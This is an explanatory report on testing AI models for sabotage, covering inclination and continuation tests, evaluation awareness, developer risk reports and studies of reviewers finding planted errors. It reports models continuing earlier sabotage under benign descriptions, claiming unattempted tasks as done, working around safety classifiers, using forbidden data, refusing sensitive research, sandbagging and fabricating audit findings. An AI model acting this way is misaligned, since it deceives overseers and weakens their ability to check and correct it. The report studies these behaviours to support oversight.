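Testers also need to know how often honest work contains the same kind of error. Suppose 4% of ordinary reports contain an error that leads to the wrong filter, compared with 6% of reports from a model under suspicion. With 200 reports in each group, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

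Anthropic published an early set of these tests in 2024 in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton, Wagner and colleagues). They included tests of whether a model could steer people's decisions through the documents it gave them, and whether it could insert bugs into code. Later researchers call these decision sabotage and code sabotage. The filter report is an example of decision sabotage, since the agent never touches either filter and relies on a manager to make the wrong choice.

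### Ability and inclination

In an ability test, researchers tell the model to sabotage a task and measure how often it succeeds. In an inclination test, they give it an ordinary task where it could commit sabotage, but don't tell it to. In a continuation test, the model takes over a task that another model has already begun to sabotage.

| Test | What the model receives | What a high rate would show |
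|---|---|---|
| Ability | A task and an order to sabotage it | The model can do it when told to |
| Continuation | A half-finished task with sabotage under way | The model may carry on what another has started |
| Inclination | A task and an opportunity | The model may do it unasked |

When a model alters a number in an ability test, it is following a researcher's instruction, one that hardly any real user will give. A 30% success rate in such a test therefore doesn't mean that the model would sabotage 30% of its work, or even that it would sabotage any of it.

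Ability still matters, because a model that fails at sabotage even when it tries isn't much of a danger, whatever its inclinations. This argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The argument also assumes that the model did its best in the test, and *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that some models have shown signs of covert underperformance.

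Telling a model to sabotage its work is also useful for testing the people and software that look for sabotage. If current models rarely or never sabotage their work unasked, researchers have few or no natural cases to practise on and have to produce their own.

Sometimes the instruction could be real. A dishonest employee could give it, or an attacker could place it in a document that the agent reads, and the agent would then do harm by obeying.

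### How researchers test inclination

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is one of the more detailed published descriptions of an inclination test. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 each play a research assistant inside an AI company.

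The researchers made four choices for each scenario. The first was the purpose of the research, which could be routine, such as improving a model's mathematics, or something the tested model might object to, such as weakening a model's tendency to preserve itself. The second was the tested model's job, such as writing training data or summarising experiments. The third was whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and the fourth was whether the tested model would work alone or with a user.

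A second model, Sonnet 4.5, wrote the user's messages and made up the output of every tool. If the tested model refused to help or said that it suspected a test, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. An automatic grader then read the transcript, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario.

The tested model received no order to sabotage, but in many scenarios a second model was told to convince it that the task was against its interests and to get it to sabotage the task without the user noticing. This pressure sometimes spoiled the scenario. In one case, a harmless request to improve a model's mathematics became a request to train it to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, which the tested models sometimes refused. The researchers therefore removed the pressure from some of the routine scenarios.

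The grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these, and all of those were false alarms. In most cases, the model had given a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal. Souly and colleagues' best guess is that the model had occasionally misunderstood the scenario, though they can't completely rule out sabotage. They had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune the grader with, so it is hard to say how much the grader missed.

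If sabotage is rare, nearly all the flags will be false alarms, as with the classifier that would flag about 101 invoices to catch one fraud. People therefore have to read the flagged transcripts.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the more sensitive research. They objected, for instance, that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, or that an AI shouldn't help train itself without proper human approval. These refusals weren't sabotage, because the researcher knew the work hadn't been done. When working alone, however, both models often used the tool for reporting a finished task without having attempted it. This is closer to sabotage, because it would mislead a company that relied only on that report, though anyone who looked for the work would see that it was missing.

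### Results from 2026

In April 2026 UK AISI published results for four newer models, using an improved and expanded set of tests. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios, and the model worked without human help in all of them. Refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. None of the four models sabotaged its work unprompted.

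AISI also ran a continuation test. In the filter example, the agent would get a draft that already contains the false 81 and a record showing that the previous agent changed the number on purpose. A good agent would restore the 91 and tell somebody.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued another's sabotage | Of those, reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
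| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage. If the same shares held for all the continued cases, Mythos Preview would have continued sabotage under a benign description in about 4.6% of runs, compared with roughly 0.2% to 0.3% for the two 4.6 models. That is a much bigger relative difference than 7% versus 3% or 4%. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

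These rates don't show how often a model would start sabotage, because a model may tend to continue whatever pattern it finds in its own record. AISI thinks models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but says the relationship is unclear. The direct risk is when companies pass half-finished work from one model to another, which is increasingly common.

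Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) at Google DeepMind built a similar set of tests, called Gram, for coding and research agents. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness, where the model played a role too eagerly or pursued its goal too hard. When the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed the nudges towards misbehaviour, sabotage tended to fall close to zero.

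In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. An agent might attempt one to complete its task, so this isn't necessarily sabotage of the agent's own work. But it is evidence that newer models don't always behave better.

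### How much a zero proves

As a first estimate, the usual 3/*n* rule implies that the true rate could still be as high as about 1% after 297 independent runs with no sabotage. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out 100,000 research tasks a month could have about 1,000 cases of sabotage a month. The scenarios also share many elements, so they amount to fewer than 297 independent runs.

The larger problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Let *s* be the rate at which it would sabotage work that it believes is real, and let *a* be the share of test runs in which it recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. The expected rate in the test is then

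*s* × (1 − *a*).

After 297 runs with no sabotage, *s* could be as high as

3 / (297 × (1 − *a*)).

The limit is about 2% if *a* is 0.5 and about 10% if *a* is 0.9. If the model recognises every test, a result of zero places no limit on *s*.

Nobody knows *a*, but several measurements are relevant to it. In Souly and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Even after mentioning a test, the models often treated the situation as real. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. All four models in AISI's April study could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to.

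Models don't seem to recognise the tests from the simulation itself. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through it, the best model identified the simulated transcript only 62% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Most models did worse than guessing. They did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often because they noticed how sensitive and important the work was. That may be partly unavoidable, but it matters less if a model would be equally suspicious of the same work in real life, because its behaviour in the test would still be representative.

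Newer models appear to be more aware that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. During a general audit of the model's behaviour, investigators used tools that examine its internal state. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, the 43% can't stand in for *a*.

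A model that suspects it is being tested could look better or worse than it is. If Gemini had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, more realistic simulations should have produced more sabotage, but Gram found less. A model that recognizes a scenario as artificial may misbehave because it takes that to be its role.

Another way to judge a finding of no sabotage is to check whether the testers would notice a real saboteur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had one person and an automated auditing agent examine three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two that they hadn't. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. Three is a small sample, since an audit that caught saboteurs only 37% of the time would still catch all three about once in 20 attempts. The researchers also hadn't trained these models to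 hide what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that the audit would catch a model that chooses carefully when to act. Souly and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own tests might not catch a model that acts only when it is very confident of getting away with it.

### What developers conclude about the risk

Anthropic combines evidence of this kind in risk reports to estimate how likely a model's own misaligned actions are to lead to a catastrophe. In the first report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

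Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, makes its argument in three steps. It first sets out what to expect of the model, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It then presents tests of the model's behaviour, and finally argues that the model couldn't have undermined those tests. The third step is important because the tests are worthless if the model can fool its examiners. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) summarised the verdict on the risk as low but not negligible.

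METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places. An outside review is valuable because Anthropic both estimates the risk and sells the model.

By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because it had found sabotaged research. When it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious acts or long-term strategic deception. This monitoring is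 better evidence about open misbehaviour than about a changed digit in a table, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk remained low for Mythos 5.2 in November.

### The accusations against Claude in November 2026

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. According to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), they complained that documentation described one method while the training code did something quite different. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research.

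Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude to sabotage anything, and that Claude sometimes makes mistakes, which other agents may then find. It also suggested some of the behaviour looked like excessive caution, with the model holding too firmly to rules it had set itself during a long task.

Some of the evidence against Claude came from users who pressed it about its errors until it confessed. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model that had made an honest mistake might well confess too, and if it is as likely to confess as a model that had committed sabotage, the confession doesn't change the probability of sabotage.

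A controlled comparison is much better evidence. Huxiu describes an experiment by Xinya Du. After Du corrected the experiment, the gap shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. The model also wrote about a quarter more code. This shows how easily a flawed experiment can make a model look at fault, though it doesn't clear Claude of every accusation.

The suspicion had some basis in Anthropic's earlier actions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it included safeguards that made the model less effective at some AI research, and did not tell users when they applied. It apologised within days and made the safeguards visible. With Fable 5.2, it announced that it had held back certain research skills, such as improving the design of language models, to about the level of Opus 5.5.

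A user who receives poor code can't easily tell whether the model made a mistake, the developer limited its skills, or the model chose to do badly. Each cause has a different remedy, and only the last is sabotage by the model. An inclination test has to distinguish between them, so the researchers examine a model's reasoning as well as its output where they can. Souly and colleagues had full access to the Claude models' reasoning, but not to GPT-5's.

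### Comparison with invoice fraud

The altered invoice and the altered filter report are each correct except for one number, and the normal checks cover everything but that number.

| | Altered invoice | Sabotage by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the edit | An outsider, in a message to the payer | The model, in work its owner asked for |
| What they know about the checks | What they can learn from mail and public records | Often the instructions, the files and the tests, some of which the model may have written |
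| Independent record | Usually the vendor master record, the supplier and the bank | Sometimes, such as raw test results, but often none for new work |
| Where the harm lies | Usually in one value | In one value, or spread over many choices |

The analogy holds best where the model only has to copy a value from one place to another. The raw results of the filter test serve the same purpose as the vendor master record. Anyone who compares the report with them will see 91 in one and 81 in the other, however well written the report is. The company can also use the manufacturer's defence. If software copies the counts directly from the test results into the table, the agent can write the text around them but can't enter a false number.

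This comparison also catches honest errors, and people can correct a wrong figure without deciding whether the agent meant any harm. That is useful because most wrong numbers in an agent's work will be mistakes. Confirmed fraud costs companies billions of dollars a year, but AISI has not yet confirmed a case of unprompted sabotage in these tests.

Invoice fraud and an agent's harmful edits are less alike in who makes the change. A policy of distrusting mail from strangers can stop some false invoices, but an agent's report comes from exactly where the company expects. As with an invoice from a supplier's hijacked account, the correct source doesn't help the reader judge whether the content has been altered. An intruder also has to guess at parts of the payer's routine, whereas an agent may have access to all of it.

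The record may not be independent either. If the agent ran the filter test and wrote it up, it produced both the raw results and the report, and the two can match perfectly even if both are wrong. To check them, somebody has to repeat at least part of the test, which costs far more than phoning a supplier.

Invoice fraud is also easier to discover, because the unpaid supplier eventually asks for its money, as Wildcat Contractors did after 45 days. No one is waiting for filter A, and the extra dangerous requests that filter B lets through look like the ordinary failures of an imperfect filter, so the company might never learn that it chose the wrong one.

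Copies of a model have the same training, so an inclination to sabotage could appear in thousands of tasks at once, and a second copy that reviews the work might share it. The shared training also helps defenders. Catching one invoice thief does nothing to stop the next, but one confirmed case of sabotage would give them reason to recheck everything the same model had done.

The analogy fails completely when the harm isn't in any single value. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* treats experimental design, implementation, analysis and presentation as separate stages at which sabotage can enter. An agent that plans the filter test decides which requests to include, how to set up each filter and what counts as a block. A slight bias in several of these decisions could favour filter B even if every number in the report is true. A reviewer couldn't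 fix this by changing an 81 back to 91, and would have to judge whether the decisions were reasonable, both individually and together.

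## How well reviewers find one planted change

Researchers measure how well reviewers find a harmful change by altering a detail in otherwise sound work and asking a person or a model to look for problems. The researchers know what they changed, so they can count how often the reviewer finds it.

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes a small early test in which language models found seven of 13 errors, each planted in a different computer science paper. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that models caught many more of the bugs planted in code than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

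### Errors planted in scientific papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, with up to four errors per copy, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the body, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers.

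Three similar tests used other material. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, gave each paper one error that undermined a central claim and let the model name up to ten suspicious passages.

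| Test | Material | Best result for one system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 errors in 30 preprints | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | Under 10% of comments on clean papers, for most systems |
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 papers | 71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers, for the strongest models | 72% | Not measured |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 papers with one error each | 39% within ten guesses | Not measured |

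The best results on the first three tests are close, but that is partly a coincidence of how the tests were designed. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because models found them too easily, and then made the errors harder to find. Xi and colleagues tested older models, the best of which was GPT-5, so their lower figure reflects both the models and the errors. The newest models would probably do better on all four tests.

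How many errors an agent finds also depends heavily on the instructions it gets. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the astrophysics papers with a one-sentence request for a referee report, and it found 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions on what to check, the same agent with the same tools found 61.0%. With the short request it only read each paper and replied, but with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' figures.

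*ProReviewer* (2026) tested ordinary reviews on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system listed the error among the paper's weaknesses 27% of the time. That system ran on a small model, and a stronger model might do much better, but the result suggests that a request for a general opinion may not get every number checked.

Results conflict on how easily reviewers find changed numbers. Nguyen and colleagues' best system found 85.2% of errors in experimental design and analysis, but only 47.3% of small local edits such as a flipped sign or an altered number. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, the instructed Claude Code found 91.1% of numerical errors, a higher share than for any other kind of error. A likely reason is that many of these errors contradicted another number in the same paper, and a script can detect such contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues also checked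 40 of their planted errors by hand and found that two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. Most of these seven involved changed numbers or empirical claims.

In the filter report, a reviewer could catch the false 81 if the agent had left the true 91 in an appendix. If the agent had changed the figure in both places, the report would be consistent and the reviewer would need another source to catch the error.

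Deletions were the hardest changes to find. Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system mentioned that it was missing. Judging by their individual scores, the systems would together have missed almost no errors if their misses had been independent. Adding more reviewers therefore helps, but it won't reliably catch the kinds of errors they all tend to miss.

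### What the reviewer can compare the work with

When a trusted earlier version exists, as with the contract drafts, ordinary software can list every difference and find a changed digit as easily as a changed page.

A language model is a poor substitute for that software. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, altered more than 7,500 contracts and, in one test, gave models both the original and the altered version. On one set of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" most of the time, so it flagged more than 90% of the altered contracts, but about half of those it flagged were sound. The prompt asked only whether the document contained discrepancies, and asking the model to list the differences might have helped. Litvak cites another test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted text even when given both versions.

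New work has no earlier version to compare against, so the reviewer has to work out the right value independently. The difficulty depends on whether the necessary knowledge is in the work, already known to the reviewer, or somewhere else. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted two kinds of bug in code. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. The other bugs violated only the conventions of a particular trade, such as dividing an insurance premium by 365 days when the contract requires the actual number of days. Detection rates for these ranged from 0% to 100%. For one function that used the wrong method to interpolate interest rates, all five reviews criticized something else and called the code correct.

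A reviewer who has the record of how the work was done is in a much better position. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, took 50 claims from an AI research agent's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked an auditing model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to find the altered claims. They scored it with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged claims that really were altered, and recall *R*, the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged:

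F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The auditor scored 0.965 with the agent's full research record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor was poor at identifying false claims when it couldn't check them.

The record also has to be easy to search. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on Kosmos, another research agent, changing a coverage figure in its report from the true value of 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the obvious summary file just pointed to another file that held the true number. Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent's record and so had a reason to favour it, but it is common to miss a number in a badly organised folder.

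A reviewer with access to the right source may still not use it. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers that the astrophysics preprints cited but never did, and it found 26.7% of the false citations. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it found 46.7%. On the machine learning papers, this requirement gave Skepthical no advantage, probably because the models' training had already covered that literature well.

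*PaperAnchor* (2026) gives a similar reason to make checks compulsory. It tested whether an AI writing agent would correct wrong numbers planted in its material. With a rule in its prompt, the agent corrected 11 of 36. With feedback on its numbers, or a gate that its draft had to pass, it corrected all 36. Feedback took fewer turns than the gate, 58 in total compared with 112. In another trial, which had no check, the agent corrected 14 of 24 errors that made the results look better, but only 3 of 12 neutral errors in a last digit. Both trials used only six projects, so the exact shares are uncertain.

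### What people find in an hour

Recent measurements of human reviewers are scarce. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour each to review a paper about an AI agent's research, in which the researchers had planted errors. Four had only the paper and the code, and the other four also had the research record and an AI auditor that could search it.

| | Paper and code only | With the record and an AI auditor |
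|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four people without the auditor found one planted error between them. The auditor made a large difference, although four people per group is a very small sample. The findings that matched no planted error may have been real mistakes that were already in the paper.

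Tests of what a program does can also help human reviewers. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software engineering students judged whether updates to an AI agent had preserved its behaviour. When they could see the results of added tests, they accepted fewer harmful updates and rejected fewer harmless ones. Stricter reviewing usually reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. The students' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right.

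### Why one edit is safer than five

Few companies can recheck everything. Suppose a reviewer picks 20% of the work at random and notices 80% of the errors in that part. The reviewer catches a single edit 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time. If there are *k* edits and the reviewer's chances of catching them are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*k*.

| Number of edits | Chance of catching at least one |
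|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 97% |

A saboteur who can do the damage with one edit has a good reason to make only one. A reviewer who finds a suspicious change will probably check the rest of the work, so catching one of five edits may also expose the other four.

More careful reading doesn't help much here, because a reviewer who noticed every error in the sampled 20% would still miss a single edit 80% of the time. Choosing what to check helps more. In the filter example, the decision depends on two numbers, and a reviewer who always checks those two against the raw results would catch the false 81 about 80% of the time. But an agent that knew the routine could put its edit somewhere else, so some checks should remain random.

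The independence assumption can be badly wrong. If all five edits are in one section, and the reviewer reads either all of that section or none of it, the chance of catching at least one is just under 20%.

An AI reviewer can read everything for very little money. Litvak's best system cost about $0.30 per paper. This removes the sampling problem only if the model examines all of the material. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on 60 academic papers with 180 planted changes, including reversed meanings and absurd insertions. The model found 50% of the changes when it received one paper at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches. The difference between 50% and 60% is too small to mean much with this sample.

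The model invented findings, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers, instead of reporting that it had failed to finish. A company can guard against this fairly easily by giving the reviewer one document at a time, requiring an exact quotation for each finding and using software to check that each quotation appears in the document.

### False alarms and ignored findings

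A high detection rate is useless if the reviewer also rejects most sound work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict helped more than anything else the researchers tried. Testing with artificial bugs had also hidden some of the reviewers' misses, so every planted-error result in this field calls for caution.

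False alarm rates can also be wrong if the answer key is wrong. An earlier study reported that models rejected far more correct programs when they had to explain and fix the code, not just give a verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Sabry, 2026) repeated the study and found that, for one benchmark, the original checking code never ran the tests that decide whether a program is correct. Under the original scoring, Sabry's reviewers wrongly rejected 20.3% of programs when asked to explain and fix them. With corrected labels, they wrongly rejected 5.9% when asked to explain and fix, and 3.7% when asked only for a verdict.

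Even a 3.7% false rejection rate is high when sabotage is rare. If one program in 1,000 contains a deliberate bug, the reviewer will at best reject about 37 sound programs along with it. The content classifier had the same problem with the 10,000 invoices. The proposed fixes help somewhat, because one that passes the tests gives the programmer something concrete to examine. When Sabry's reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

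Some reviewers find the problem and approve the work anyway. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gave AI reviewers plausible but wrong patches (changes to existing code). Anthropic's small model Haiku, set to high effort, accepted 28 of them, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require. *ProReviewer* also sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. A company that reads only the verdict will miss these findings.

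Asking a model directly whether someone has tampered with a text is a poor test, because earlier research found that models tend to answer yes. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which studies whether models notice changes to their own answers, avoids the question for this reason.

### Documents that models damage by accident

Models also make harmful changes when nobody wants them to. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the merged file with the original.

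Researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, crystallography and music. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Giving four GPT models basic tools for editing files made the results slightly worse.

Most rounds went almost perfectly, and about 80% of the total damage came from a few rounds that each lost at least a tenth of the score. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice because the document still looks complete.

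These results come from long chains of edits that nobody checked along the way. After two edits, the same three models still scored between 94% and 97%. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released about 16 months later, preserved 71.5%. The models of late 2026 probably do less damage. Most of the models tested already preserved nearly everything when editing Python code.

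Suppose the manufacturer in the running example asks an agent to reorganise its vendor master record. An accidental error in an account number is easier to catch than an intruder's edit, because a randomly garbled IBAN has only about a 1 in 97 chance of passing the check-digit test. But if the agent swaps the account numbers of two suppliers, both numbers will pass. The manufacturer should have software confirm that every supplier still has the same account number. A general comparison of the old and new files would be less useful, since reorganising the record changes almost every line.

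For this reason, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each field. When they asked GPT-5.4 to judge how similar two documents were, its scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' results.

### Telling an error from sabotage

A search for a deliberate change will also turn up honest mistakes. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges ruled only about 3% of them clearly false. The rest were real problems or matters of opinion. Someone looking for one act of sabotage in such a paper would have to sort through all the comments on it.

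Suppose that out of every 1,000 filter reports, 40 contain an honest wrong number and one contains a deliberate one. If a reviewer finds a wrong number, the chance that it is deliberate is 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. The direction of the error helps a little. If honest errors favour each filter equally often and the saboteur always favours filter B, the chance that an error favouring B is deliberate is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Both figures would be higher if the model made fewer honest errors, so sabotage would be easier to recognise.

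Several errors that all favour the same result are stronger evidence of sabotage than a single error. Five independent honest mistakes would all favour filter B only one time in 32. But honest mistakes often aren't independent, because a single bug in a script can shift every number in the same direction. A saboteur who makes only one edit leaves no such pattern.

Investigators can also examine evidence other than the edit. In its tests of research sabotage, UK AISI compared models' reasoning with their output, which can reveal a plan that isn't visible in the finished work. The output alone is often ambiguous. For example, all the models sometimes completed only part of a task, and a half-finished task looks much the same whether the model was careless or unwilling. Treutlein and colleagues examined the model itself for a tendency to sabotage, so they didn't have to explain any particular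 mistake.

Correcting the number, or having software copy it from the raw results, prevents the harm even if no one knows whether the error was deliberate.

Queen and colleagues dealt with a real case of this kind. While their agent was building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, it downloaded test data it had been told not to use, which could have made its results look better than they were. An AI auditor traced the problem to one round of the work. The team restored the state saved before that round, blocked the relevant web addresses and ran the rest again. They then checked that the later rounds hadn't used the data. None of these steps depended on knowing why the agent had downloaded the data.

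Intent matters more when the company decides whether to keep using the model. But the company shouldn't wait for proof of sabotage before rechecking the model's other work, because a bug in a shared script or a misunderstood instruction can cause the same error in every report the agent writes.
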